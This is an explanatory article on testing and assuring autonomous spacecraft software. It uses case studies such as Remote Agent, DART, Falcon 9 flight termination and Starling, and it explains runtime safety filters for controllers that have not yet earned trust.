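Stress testing deliberately searches for failures. In adaptive stress testing, which Hobbs and colleagues used in their simple simulations, a search program uses the results of earlier runs to steer later ones towards failure. It can find weaknesses that random tests would take years to reach. Because stress tests are designed to provoke failures, the share that fail is not an estimate of how often the software would fail in flight.

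In fault injection, engineers deliberately make part of the system go wrong. The LADEE team simulated problems from abnormal temperatures to stuck thrusters, and wrote a program to check whether the right response came within the allowed time. Sometimes the simulated craft dropped into safe mode and sent back so little data that the program could find the response but not the event that should have caused it. These tests passed, but the team labelled them demonstrations only. Hobbs and colleagues had not yet injected faults into their hardware tests, so those eight tests are no evidence that the controller can cope with a failed wheel.

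### Checking software without running it

Static analysis tools check code for mistakes without running it. People can also do this by reading the code, which is slow but effective. LADEE's reviewers logged about 1,150 hours of formal inspection and found about 750 defects, or roughly 0.65 an hour.

Formal methods use mathematics or exhaustive search to establish whether software obeys a stated rule. *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021) describes two main kinds. A model checker explores every state that a model of the program can reach. If a state breaks the rule, the checker can list the steps that led there. In theorem proving, people use software to construct a proof that the system always obeys the rule.

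These methods can cover cases that no tester would think to try, but in 2022 Chien listed four obstacles to using them on space autonomy:

- **Specification.** Engineers have to state precisely what the software must do. Writing this takes a great deal of work, and the statement may itself be wrong.
- **Representation.** Spacecraft problems mix geometry, time, resources, continuous quantities and on/off states, and formal languages struggle to describe them all together.
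- **Tractability.** The number of states grows very quickly. Twenty independent switches have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion.
- **Expertise.** Few people know both the methods and the spacecraft well enough to build a useful model. World-class specialists analysed the Curiosity rover's critical code for concurrency errors.

In most of the missions that Chien reviewed, formal methods meant little more than static analysis. Gundy-Burlet considered formal analysis of LADEE's complete flight software intractable. The LADEE team instead wrote requirements as logical statements and automatically checked the data from each test run against them. These checks can catch violations in those runs but can't rule them out in situations the team didn't test.

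Newer tools make some formal verification work easier. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes templates that turn written requirements into formal statements, which a model checker or theorem prover then checks. An engineer still has to judge whether the original requirement was right. Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, shows why that matters. Engineers had formally verified it, but in orbit its software could not distinguish certain joint-sensor faults from genuinely high torque. The control system froze for safety and waited for instructions from Houston.

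Released software has usually been through some of these checks and still contains faults. Chien cites a survey of military systems that found 5 to 55 residual defects per thousand lines, along with a much lower rate for the Space Shuttle. These figures are historical, and the surveys may have counted defects differently, so they are a poor basis for predicting the defects in a new program.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

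NASA's Remote Agent software deadlocked during its flight experiment in May 1999, despite a large test campaign and some early model checking. It ran on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test new technologies. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the developers' own report, describes the software's three main parts. A planner turned goals, such as thrusting for up to 12 hours, into a schedule of tasks. An executive turned the tasks into commands and carried them out. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the craft to identify failures and suggest repairs.

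During the experiment, Remote Agent commanded the ion engine, the camera, the navigation and attitude-control software, and some power switches. The team fed it false readings to simulate faults, including a camera switch stuck on and a thruster valve stuck shut. A single command from the ground or from the craft's fault protection could turn off the experiment.

The Remote Agent team had six kinds of ground testbed. Workstations could simulate a mission 35 times faster than real time, while the most realistic testbeds ran in real time and were in heavy demand. On one of these, the team managed only ten tests in four weeks. It therefore ran 269 planner tests on workstations and more than 300 tests on simple processor boards, and repeated both sets for six software releases. Only two tests ran on the most realistic testbed. The developers expected results to carry over because Remote Agent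 exchanged the same kinds of messages with the rest of the software on every testbed. This was a fair assumption about Remote Agent's logic, but it was less sound for timing.

Over two years, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports. Many of the planner's problems appeared late, partly because testers had assumed turns would take at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour. The automatically generated tests covered pairs of parameters, but one failure depended on three: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next session of navigation photographs, and the length of a turn. For the final two-day scenario, the team worked out when the plan's structure would change and tested 88 start times around those moments, out of a possible 172,800. This exposed two more bugs.

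As the flight approached, the team became reluctant to change the software. A review board rejected 18 of 66 requested changes, including six of the last ten, because each new version would have been tested less than the one it replaced. Often the board chose to leave a known bug in place and avoid the conditions that would trigger it.

A separate NASA group had used a model checker called SPIN on part of the executive in 1997. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one more week. They found five errors, four of which arose when concurrent tasks ran in an unexpected order.

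One of those errors was in a task that checked for changes and, if it found none, slept until the next signal. If a signal arrived after the check but before the task fell asleep, the task missed it. The fix was to make the check and the decision to sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt.

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May. Almost at once, the planner began searching through many more possibilities than it had in a ground rehearsal under supposedly identical conditions. The team later found that the spacecraft and the ground testbed had different files of target asteroids, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem from the one in the rehearsal.

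By about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team could see that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine on time. Two tasks in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same kind of mistake that SPIN had found in 1997, but in different code that the developers had written after the formal analysis ended.

The deadlock had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, said in an article by McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. By the zero-failure formula, that would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about one in a thousand runs, but only if the tasks ran with the same mix of timings in flight. Task timing depends on the operating system and what else is running, so the ground tests did not represent flight conditions.

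The developers found the fault by late Tuesday afternoon, helped by recorded messages between Remote Agent's parts. They wrote a correction, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock seemed unlikely to recur. The developers designed and tested a new six-hour scenario overnight, and Remote Agent flew it on Friday with the fault still in place. This time a message about the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, which made Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state wrong. The error did no harm, and the experiment met all its objectives. When the team wrote its report, nobody had established why the message was lost.

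That same Friday, the developers gave the formal-methods group the executive's source code and challenged it to find the deadlock. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled those lines without being told which ones looked wrong, then ran a model checker, which reported the deadlock on Sunday. The group already knew that the problem involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some members recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise is therefore better evidence that model checking can confirm a suspicion quickly than that it could have searched the whole program.

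Of the surprises in flight, more formal analysis on the ground would most plausibly have caught the deadlock. The problem with the asteroid files needed better control of the test setup. The developers already knew that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages and had considered a remedy, but it was beyond the scope of the experiment.

### The DART collision

Even a very large number of simulator runs could have missed the critical fault in NASA's Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) mission. NASA launched DART on 15 April 2005 to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM without human help, and the spacecraft could not receive commands. About 11 hours into a planned 24-hour mission, DART ran into the satellite. Both stayed in orbit, but DART met none of its 14 requirements for close-range operations, according to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*.

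DART's navigation software compared its estimates of the spacecraft's position and speed with measurements. When the two differed too much, it discarded the estimates and restarted from the main GPS receiver's readings. The receiver's velocity was always wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so the new estimates soon drifted too. This cycle repeated about every three minutes, and the thrusters wasted fuel responding to the bad data.

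The velocity error was a known bug that nobody had corrected, but the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly. Most of the team didn't know that the navigation software used the measured velocity, so they saw no reason to include the error in the simulation.

The software might still have recovered if engineers had not changed the gain, a setting that controls how much weight the software gives to measurements relative to its own estimate. They changed it after a missing unit conversion was found in the simulation, when most of the hardware-in-the-loop testing was already done. Under pressure to launch on time, the project did not test the new gain with the flight hardware and software. Investigators later showed that the original gain would have broken the cycle.

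To switch to accurate distance measurements for its final approach, DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius and 200 metres behind the satellite. It missed the sphere by less than two metres and continued with good information about the satellite's direction but not its distance. The collision-avoidance software used the same faulty navigation data, so it failed from the same cause as the system it was supposed to protect, as had happened with Ariane 5's two inertial units. At impact, it calculated that DART was 130 metres from the satellite and backing away, when DART was moving towards the satellite at 1.5 metres per second.

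Fault injection might have helped DART, but the project's failure analysis concentrated on complete failures of navigation equipment and didn't consider equipment that kept working but produced slightly wrong data. The investigators recommended that NASA check simulators as rigorously as flight software. They also found that DART had inherited features from the Pegasus rocket, including a largely fixed sequence of commands that worked for a launch but could not adapt to unexpected events in orbit.

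Testing more task timings could have exposed the deadlock in Remote Agent, but more DART runs with the same simulator would only have made a false result look more certain.

### Building an assurance case

By the end of a test campaign, a team has simulation results, test logs, proofs and review notes that rest on different assumptions. An assurance case organises them into an argument that a system is acceptable for its intended use. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on reviewing such arguments automatically, describes an assurance case as a hierarchy of claims in which evidence supports the lower claims and the lower claims support the higher ones. The top claim should specify the software version, task, operating conditions and acceptable risk, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026).

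Engineers at JPL tried this with planning software they were adding to a small satellite already in orbit. Smith, Feather and colleagues (2020) reported in *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control* that the argument drew attention to interactions between the old and new software. In six meetings of about an hour each, the team confirmed existing protections, found one that needed particular care, and identified possible hazards in features it might use later. The software engineers found the approach useful for discussion but did not adopt it for their formal reviews. Smith and colleagues attributed this to reluctance to depart from JPL's usual format.

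For example, a new spacecraft might approach a satellite to inspect it, relying on abort software that has never flown to stop the approach if the distance estimate becomes unreliable. The top claim might be that version 1.0 will keep the craft at least 20 metres from the satellite during an approach at half a metre per second to a holding point 50 metres away, even with one thruster valve stuck shut.

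| Supporting claim | Evidence from the ground | Does it need flight? |
|---|---|---|
| The software orders a stop for every fault on the list | Model checking of the logic; tests of the compiled program | No |
| The order goes out within one second, even when the computer is busy | Processor-in-the-loop tests at peak load; model checking of task order | No, if the load in flight stays within the tested range |
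| A separate distance sensor detects a bad estimate | Hardware-in-the-loop tests with injected errors; robotic-arm tests under lamps | Yes, for the real satellite in real sunlight |
| The thrusters stop the craft in time | Thrust measurements; closed-loop simulations with a stuck valve | Yes, for the complete craft in orbit |
| The simulator is accurate enough to support the other claims | Comparison with equipment tests and earlier missions | Yes, for this craft and this approach |
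| The list of faults is complete enough | Hazard analysis; review by outsiders | Flight can reveal omissions but can't prove that none remain |

Suppose the thrusters normally slow the craft by 0.01 metres per second every second. It then needs 12.5 metres to stop, plus half a metre for the one-second delay. If a stuck valve halves the braking force, the total rises to 25.5 metres. The craft has 30 metres to stop if the abort begins at the 50-metre holding point, so by this calculation the claim holds. But if the thrusters are also 20 percent weaker in orbit than in the simulator, the craft needs almost 32 metres and exceeds the limit.

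The argument is also weaker than the table suggests, because the evidence about the sensor and the evidence about the thrusters may both come from the same simulator. If that simulator contains a mistake like the one in DART's, both sets of results could be wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering this kind of dependence. A reviewer should therefore ask which assumptions each piece of evidence depends on, and give less credit to a second result that depends on the same assumption as the first.

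The team can collect some of the missing flight evidence before the craft approaches the satellite. It can fire the thrusters at a safe distance, measure how quickly the craft slows, and rerun the stopping calculation with the result. If the thrust is 20 percent low, a slower approach would restore the margin. At 0.4 metres per second, the craft would need only about 20 metres to stop, even with the stuck valve.

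## Giving software authority in steps during flight

A team that test-fires its thrusters before approaching a satellite gets some flight evidence that they work before relying on them. Decision-making software is harder to test because a real test means letting it decide something. Hobbs and colleagues call the result a "trust gap", an idea from a 2023 paper led by Hobbs. Managers don't trust the software enough to allow much testing, so engineers can't test it enough to earn that trust.

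Customers can widen the gap by preferring software that has already flown. The technology chief of ExLabs, a company preparing a mission to the asteroid Apophis, said in The Debrief's *A Mission That Pushes the Boundaries of Commercial Space* that the company wants autonomy that is "not only intelligent, but flight-proven". That preference is sensible for a spacecraft 100 million kilometres from Earth, but it requires someone else to fly the software first.

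Hobbs and colleagues argue that people's trust should match how well a system performs in the situation at hand. If so, managers can give the software a little authority, watch what it does, and then decide whether to give it more.

| Method | What the software may do | What the team can learn | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Make decisions that nothing carries out | Whether its decisions on live data are sensible | How the spacecraft would respond to them |
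| Reversible trial | Act where a mistake is cheap or easy to undo | How the spacecraft responds | Decisions that nobody can undo |
| Ground approval | Propose an action and wait | Whether its plans are good enough for people to accept | Decisions that leave no time for approval |
| Gradual extension | Act alone on a few tasks, then on more | Whether it copes as the job grows | Each new task, until the software tries it |

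Shadow mode means running software on live data in flight and recording its decisions without carrying them out. It suits decisions that the software makes once, such as whether to abort. It is less useful for testing a controller that makes a correction every second, because the sensor readings show the effects of another controller's commands. A controller with a harmful delay could therefore look fine in shadow mode, as it can when tested on a recording.

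If operators on the ground approve 59 plans in a row, the zero-failure formula suggests that fewer than one plan in 20 is bad, but only if the operators would have caught a bad one. After approving 50 good plans, they may not read the next one closely. They could guard against this by solving some of the problems themselves before they see the software's plans.

### Software that can destroy a rocket

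A rocket that veers off course can endanger people on the ground, so launch ranges require a way to destroy it. Traditionally, a safety officer watched the rocket's track and sent a destruct command if the rocket strayed too far. In an autonomous flight termination system, software on the rocket makes that decision. Terminating a flight by mistake destroys a healthy rocket and its payload, and failing to terminate one when necessary could kill people.

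In *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy*, Prokop, Dorney and colleagues describe how SpaceX's Falcon 9 came to use software that can order the rocket's destruction in flight. SpaceX wanted to bring back several boosters at once and to launch crews, and a failing rocket can become dangerous faster than a person can react. NASA, the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA developed the core software, and SpaceX added a layer to fit it to the rocket. The software takes the rocket's position, speed and attitude from satellite navigation and inertial sensors, and checks them against rules written for each mission. For example, it might destroy the rocket if the rocket would land beyond a certain line if its engines stopped now. Engineers build these rules from the types that human safety officers already use.

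Either of two redundant boxes can command the vehicle's destruction. This makes a missed termination less likely but adds a second box that could send the command by mistake, so the system is also required to keep any single fault from triggering it.

The developers first tested the system on sounding rockets, which make short flights into space and fall back. It then flew on 13 Falcon 9 launches in shadow mode. It first flew as the primary system on 19 February 2017, and Prokop and colleagues reported that every Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy launch since then had used it. SpaceX estimated that it halved the company's range-related costs.

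Thirteen correct decisions in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of about one in five. The system was supposed to be 99.9 percent reliable at 95 percent confidence. Showing that through flights alone would have taken 2,995 successes in a row, so most of the evidence must have come from the ground.

Normal flights also test only half of the system's job, because the right decision on a rocket that stays on course is to do nothing. Shadow mode could therefore show that noisy sensors or a badly drawn boundary didn't cause a false destruct order, but software that could not order destruction at all would have passed the same test.

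As evidence that the system would correctly terminate a failing rocket, Prokop and colleagues point mainly to its design: rules taken from human practice, complete independence from the rocket's other systems, redundant boxes and sensors, and hazard reports for crewed flights. They report no flight in which the system destroyed a failing Falcon 9. When SpaceX gave the system authority, the evidence for correct termination came from design, analysis and testing, as it does for any emergency code that has never run in flight.

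Engineers can get a little more evidence from a healthy rocket. In shadow mode, they could load a second set of rules with a boundary that the rocket will cross, and check that the software orders destruction at the right moment. On the ground, they can feed the software simulated failures. Neither test shows whether the explosives will break up the rocket as intended. On the first full launch of SpaceX's much larger Starship, in April 2023, the autonomous system ordered destruction and the charges fired, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

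After 500 normal launches without a mistaken termination order, the upper bound on wrongful termination would be 0.6 percent per flight. There would still be no bound on missed terminations, because none of those launches would have needed to be terminated.

NASA had the same difficulty on a larger scale with the Space Launch System, its rocket for sending crews beyond Earth orbit. The rocket's fault-management software has more than 200 algorithms, and analysts considered over 1,600 failure scenarios, few of which will occur on a real flight. NASA tests each algorithm in simulators and laboratories, but uses analysis to decide whether it is worth having. For example, if an engine failure that would kill the crew occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an abort algorithm would save them nine times out of ten, the algorithm prevents an average of 0.9 lost crews per 1,000 flights. If it also aborts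 one healthy flight in 2,000, it loses an average of half a mission per 1,000 flights. NASA makes this comparison for each scenario and adds up the results for each algorithm.

### From a six-month trial to twelve years of operations

Errors were less serious for the Autonomous Sciencecraft, the software that chose Earth Observing One's pictures. It used machine learning for part of its image analysis, and a planner called CASPER revised the schedule. A bad plan might waste a day's pictures, but several protective layers separated the planner from the equipment. According to Chien, a preflight safety review examined more than 80 ways incorrect operations could harm the satellite.

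The six-month trial went well enough for NASA to keep the software in charge of the satellite's operations until the mission ended in 2017.

The first six months alone could not have justified the next twelve years of operation. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, software that has run for half a year without failing has only about a 4 percent chance of running for twelve more years without a failure. The Autonomous Sciencecraft did have anomalies, but the extension was reasonable because the satellite could survive them.

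A long, low-risk trial was also a good way to find the system-engineering problems behind most of those anomalies. For example, a planner might allow ten minutes for a download that takes twelve. Its code would be correct and would pass a test that used the same ten-minute figure, but the mistake would show up in the first week of real operations.

Success in one role did not give every program on Earth Observing One the same authority. NASA later flew Livingstone 2, a fault-diagnosis program, on the satellite as a further experiment, but never used it operationally. CASPER later flew on IPEX, a small satellite with no active attitude control, so its plans had fewer operating rules to follow.

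### Earning authority again on each Mars rover

AEGIS, a program that chooses rocks to study, has worked on three Mars rovers. At the end of a day's drive, the rover takes a wide picture. AEGIS outlines the rocks in it, ranks them by criteria that scientists have set, and points an instrument at the highest-ranked one. The rover can then take a measurement that it would otherwise have missed.

JPL's engineers retested AEGIS for each rover, on equipment ranging from workstations to full rovers on the ground. Retesting made sense because the program's job kept changing. On Opportunity it aimed a camera, and the main danger was pointing the camera at the Sun, but on Curiosity it aimed a laser that could hit the rover itself. Years of safe photography was not evidence that AEGIS would keep a laser off the rover's own equipment.

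The tests covered awkward cases, such as an image with no rocks in it, and AEGIS made its own safety checks without relying on the rover's. On Mars, the operators let it carry out only part of the sequence at first and added steps as each trial succeeded. A first trial might stop once the software had picked a rock, so that scientists could see whether they agreed with its choice.

AEGIS improved the missions but was not essential to them, and Prokop and colleagues concluded that this made low risk crucial. A mission that can succeed without a program has little reason to accept much risk from it.

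Perseverance's onboard scheduler needs far more authority, since it is meant to control most of the rover's activities, including when the rover sleeps and wakes. In 2022, Chien said the target for putting it into operation was 2023. JPL also had a ground version that could explain possible plans and their outcomes to the operations team. People can examine a scheduler's decisions much more easily on Earth, and what they learn helps them judge the version that will run on Mars.

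### Rehearsing a docking

Europe's first Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), a cargo craft of nearly 20 tonnes, had to dock itself to an occupied space station on its first flight. The station's partners required it to pass demonstrations first. After its launch on 9 March 2008, the craft demonstrated its collision-avoidance manoeuvre at a safe distance from the station. On 29 March it approached to about 3.5 kilometres and then left on command. Two days later it came within about 11 metres of the docking port and backed away. Controllers checked the results before each new step, and the craft docked on 3 April.

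This order meant that the ATV tested its escape before its approach. Three years earlier, nobody had known that DART's collision avoidance didn't work until the spacecraft hit its target. The ATV rehearsals tested the sensors, thrusters and software in real conditions while the craft was still far enough away to retreat, so only the last few metres and the contact were new on the day of the docking.

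### Starling

NASA's Starling mission, four small satellites launched in July 2023, has tried several ways of extending authority. One of its experiments, ROMEO, was supposed to plan and carry out manoeuvres to keep the satellites in formation. *Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* (Miller, Adams and colleagues, 2024) explains how ground approval worked. The software made a plan about an hour before a satellite's first radio contact of the day and sent it down. The team checked whether the manoeuvres would bring the satellite too close to anything else, then made a Go/No-Go decision. The satellite could carry out the plan only with the team's permission, 24 hours after the software had made it. A plan could change the satellite's speed by at most 0.6 metres per second in total and 0.292 metres per second in one manoeuvre.

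The first plan arrived on 1 February 2024 and called for a total change of 4.56 metres per second, more than seven times the limit. Later plans called for about 1.2 metres per second, which was still too much. In March the software stopped producing plans, and the team discovered that the navigation program was miscalculating the tilt and orientation of the orbit. The team could not correct the error, so it switched to using position data directly from the satellite's GPS receiver. The software then produced plans that met every limit.

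The Starling team then ran the execution software with its ability to command the satellite switched off, a form of shadow mode, and found that the software was not sending commands at the right time. ROMEO had not carried out any manoeuvres by the time the primary mission ended in May 2024, and the team used manual commands to keep the formation together.

The satellites did better during an extended mission. According to NASA's *What is Starling*, updated in March 2026, Starling took part in a simulated close approach with one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. It accepted responsibility for moving out of the way, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself. Because it made a real manoeuvre in response to a simulated threat, this was a reversible trial of a decision that may one day be urgent.

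On its page, NASA also credits ROMEO with demonstrating formation manoeuvres during the first phase of the mission, which contradicts Miller and colleagues' account. An engineer who treated this summary as evidence of flight heritage would credit the software with manoeuvres that its own team could not get it to perform.

In another experiment, the satellites had to agree on which GPS signals to use for studying the upper atmosphere. A wrong choice carried little risk because each satellite sent all its GPS data to the ground regardless, so no scientific data was lost. This also let the team compare each choice with the best one available. Three of the four satellites took part. In one test period, when their plans differed, they agreed again after about two seconds on average, well within the goal of five minutes. For the extended mission, the team planned to let the same software switch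 the radios that link the satellites on and off, so its choices would affect the equipment.

A third experiment estimates orbits from pictures taken by the satellites' star trackers. NASA first processed these images with software on the ground. Miller and colleagues describe four navigation modes, from one that starts with orbit estimates from the ground to one in which several satellites find their own orbits without GPS. They tried the last mode twice in orbit in May 2024, but hardware problems stopped it. They then ran a copy of the flight software on the ground, using about 3,300 images from an earlier flight period and simulated messages between the satellites. Because the images were real, this is good evidence about the method, but it doesn't show that the satellites could run the whole process themselves.

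The work has since moved on board. In August 2026, NASA reported on FALCON, a system that compares objects in the star trackers' pictures with an onboard catalogue of about 20,000 known objects. FALCON worked out Starling's own orbit. In a separate experiment, it improved the known orbits of more than 200 other objects over three days without help from operators. NASA planned to extend the experiment later that year so that all four satellites could share their tracking data.

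### AstroForge's plan to do without commands

AstroForge, a Californian company that hopes to mine asteroids, plans a much larger step. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reported that the company intends its Autonomy-1 spacecraft to complete its whole mission after separation without receiving a command. The claim to be first needs some qualification. Sputnik 1 also received no commands, although it had almost nothing to decide. DART had to make many decisions without being able to receive commands, and it failed within half a day.

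AstroForge has little flight history. It lost its first spacecraft early in 2025, according to Aerospace America. Its next, DeepSpace-2, was due to launch in 2026 and spend three to nine months travelling to an asteroid, mainly to verify the spacecraft's performance. The company says its spacecraft can operate for more than a week without contact, as reported in SatNow's *AstroForge Advances DeepSpace Bus for Commercial Deep Space Payload Missions*.

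A week of operating without human help is useful evidence, but a whole mission is much harder. Suppose a spacecraft has a 2 percent chance each week of meeting a problem that only people can solve. Its chance of getting through one week is 98 percent, but its chance of getting through a 26-week mission is only 59 percent. Small faults can also build up. A spacecraft that copes with a failed sensor in the first month may have no spare when another fails in the fifth.

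Operators can still monitor a spacecraft that flies without commands. In *Flight Software at AstroForge*, Gialich, the company's chief executive, says that successful flight software gives operators clear and useful information, among other things. If Autonomy-1 reports home and its operators can step in, the plan is an ambitious but supervised trial, in which one rescue command would break the record of flying without commands but save the spacecraft. If they can't step in, the company would be repeating DART's arrangement for much longer.

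The attempt has some merit, because only a long flight without help can show whether software copes with months of accumulated faults, and a private company with an uncrewed probe can reasonably accept a risk that a national space agency would not. NASA's plan for onboard navigation is more modest. Its AstroNav software will fly as a technology demonstration on CAPSTONE 02, a lunar orbiter that NASA aims to launch in late 2027.

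### Whether the industry is too cautious

Some people think this caution does more harm than good. Lorenzo Feruglio, whose company AIKO sells AI software for satellites, blamed hesitancy and old infrastructure for slow adoption in an interview summarised in Space Foundation's *What You Missed on the Vector Episode 24* (2025). Stahl (2025), in *Exploration on autopilot*, wrote that reliance on human control prevents missions that need quick, complicated decisions. Nobody counts the discoveries those missions would have made, so this loss is easy to overlook.

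In *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations*, Halliwell, an investor and former technology chief of the satellite operator SES, says that even a mid-size group of satellites can face dozens of close-approach warnings a day, too many for people to assess one by one. With more automation, operators would still set the rules, review anomalies and step in when something looked wrong.

The case for caution is that satellites are expensive and hard to repair, and AI is hard to understand. Analysys Mason's *Space industry players must develop a clear strategy* cited these reasons in 2024 for AI's minimal effect on the space industry.

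The flights described here support limiting software's authority more than they support limiting trials. Starling's limits and approvals took some of its team's time, but they stopped plans that would have used far too much propellant. On Falcon 9, the software took over the job after its shadow flights ended. Caution does the most harm when it prevents teams from gathering any evidence about the software. Shadow mode uses computing power, radio time and people's attention, but refusing it is hard to defend when a mission can spare them.

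Stepwise authority also works fastest in Halliwell's busy fleets, because their operators could compare thousands of shadow decisions with their own in a few months. The case for faster adoption is strongest in crowded orbits, where its supporters can get most of what they want without skipping any steps. In deep space, somebody will have to accept a decision based on much less flight evidence.

### Landings and other one-time manoeuvres

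A Mars lander cannot pause its descent and back away while controllers study the data. It reaches the ground within minutes of entering the atmosphere, and controllers on Earth learn of each event too late to approve the next step. New landing software could run in shadow mode while an older system flew the descent, but each lander would supply only one trial, and the next might be years away. Entering orbit around another planet poses much the same problem, because a craft that misses its engine burn usually flies past the planet.

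Teams can still rehearse where gravity is weak. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft practised its descent to the asteroid Bennu twice in 2020, turning back each time, before it touched the surface. Teams can also try some functions safely earlier in the same mission or on a previous one. Orion, NASA's crew capsule, has software that navigates by pictures of the Earth and Moon if contact with the ground is lost. After more than 21,000 test cases on the ground, NASA planned the software's final validation with real pictures on the outbound leg of the uncrewed Artemis I mission.

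For a landing, the nearest substitute is often a flight on Earth. In November 2026, NASA (2026) reported promising results from flying its SPLICE landing-navigation equipment on a drone. A drone gives the software real movement and sensor readings, and the team can repeat the flight the next day. The drone can't reproduce another planet's gravity or the dust that a landing engine throws up.

The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity needed another approach to land in 2004. Each came down on a parachute, fired rockets to slow itself and dropped the rest of the way inside airbags. A strong crosswind could have made a rover hit the ground too fast for its airbags, and nobody could predict the wind. The DIMES software therefore photographed the ground during the descent, tracked a feature from one picture to the next and calculated the sideways speed so that the rockets could correct it. It had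 20 seconds to do this, using 40 percent of the processor's capacity.

A false reading could have wrecked a landing that would otherwise have succeeded, so the requirements allowed DIMES to produce no estimate up to 10 percent of the time but a wrong one less than 0.1 percent of the time. Its designers gave it four chances to produce an estimate and built in checks to reject unreliable ones. They tested it in simulations and in field trials that were as realistic as they could make them. Both rovers landed safely, but two landings are far too few to confirm an error rate of one in a thousand. The designers had no chance to extend the software's authority from one landing to the next, so they limited it within each landing by letting DIMES influence the descent only if an estimate passed its checks.

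## Safety limits around software that has not earned trust

A runtime safeguard, a separate mechanism that monitors a controller in operation and limits, corrects or replaces its commands, extends the idea behind DIMES's checks.

The controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. It needed no information about why the aircraft was diving. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) presents this rescue as a model for controlling complex software.

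The same reasoning could let an unproven controller fly with less evidence behind it:

- Engineers know which states would endanger the spacecraft.
- The safeguard detects that such a state is coming while there is still time to act.
- Some response will keep the spacecraft safe.
- The safeguard itself has good evidence behind it.
- Therefore, the controller's errors can't cause those particular harms.

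A safeguard can greatly reduce the number of turns needed as evidence. Suppose a team wants at most a one-in-10,000 chance of a dangerous spin on each turn. By the zero-failure formula, the controller alone would need about 30,000 good turns to support that claim. If a safeguard catches 99 percent of dangerous commands, the controller can issue one as often as every hundredth turn. Supporting this would take about 300 good turns for the controller and about 300 successful interventions for the safeguard, which engineers can trigger deliberately. But multiplying the two failure rates to get one in 10,000 is valid only if the controller and the safeguard fail independently.

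*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proved that a safety guarantee can hold for any controller, even a malicious one. Every command must pass through a safeguard, the safeguard must permit no dangerous commands, and the fallback must be sound. The controller then affects only how well the mission goes, so a team could retrain a neural network controller without redoing the safety argument.

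Small risks in the safeguard add up. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of permitting something dangerous, the 900 checks in a 15-minute experiment add at most 0.09 percentage points to the total risk. Over a year of checks at the same rate of one per second, this upper bound exceeds 100 percent, so it no longer guarantees any level of safety.

### Switching to a backup controller

The simplest safeguard, called the Simplex architecture, switches between two controllers. An advanced controller flies the craft until a monitor switches control to a simpler one that engineers have verified.

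Suppose the inspection craft from the earlier abort example, which needs 12.5 metres to stop from half a metre per second, is approaching a forbidden zone around a satellite. Once a second, the monitor works out whether the backup could still stop the craft if the main controller's next command went ahead:

1. At 13.2 metres from the zone, the controller wants to keep going. One second later the craft would be 12.7 metres away and could still stop, so the monitor allows the command.
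2. At 12.7 metres, another second would leave only 12.2 metres. The monitor rejects the command and the backup starts braking.
3. The craft stops about 0.2 metres outside the zone.

At ten metres the craft would still have been outside the zone, but it could not have avoided entering it. A safeguard therefore has to distinguish the states the rules allow from the smaller set from which the craft can stay safe. It also needs an accurate model of the craft, because a craft with weaker thrusters than the model assumes would end up inside the zone.

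This kind of monitor can also be too cautious, because it assumes that the backup manoeuvre starts at once and ignores what the main controller was about to do. It might take control of the craft just before the main controller would have swerved safely past the zone. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) identifies this short-sightedness as a weakness shared by several methods.

### Filtering a command

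A filter leaves the main controller in charge but changes an unsafe command to the nearest safe one. If u* is the command that the controller wants and u is the one that the spacecraft carries out, the filter solves

minimise (u − u*)² subject to u being safe

For example, a satellite must not spin faster than 20 degrees per second. Let ω be its present rate of spin and u its acceleration, in degrees per second every second. Engineers might require that the satellite use up no more than half of its remaining margin each second:

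u ≤ 0.5 × (20 − ω)

At 18 degrees per second, the largest permitted acceleration is 1, so the filter reduces a command of 3 to 1 but leaves a command of 0.5 unchanged. At 22 degrees per second, the largest permitted acceleration is −1, so the filter makes the satellite slow down regardless of the controller's command. The permitted acceleration falls smoothly as the satellite nears its rotation speed limit. This is the main idea behind control barrier functions, a common way to build such filters.

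With one variable, a safety filter just cuts off the controller's command at the limit, but with several, a computer has to search for the command closest to the controller's that satisfies every limit. Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, simulated a craft capturing a tumbling satellite, using filters that kept it inside a cone-shaped approach corridor and limited its rotation, among other things. The search fails if no available command satisfies all the limits, so designers have to make the filter act while the craft can still brake.

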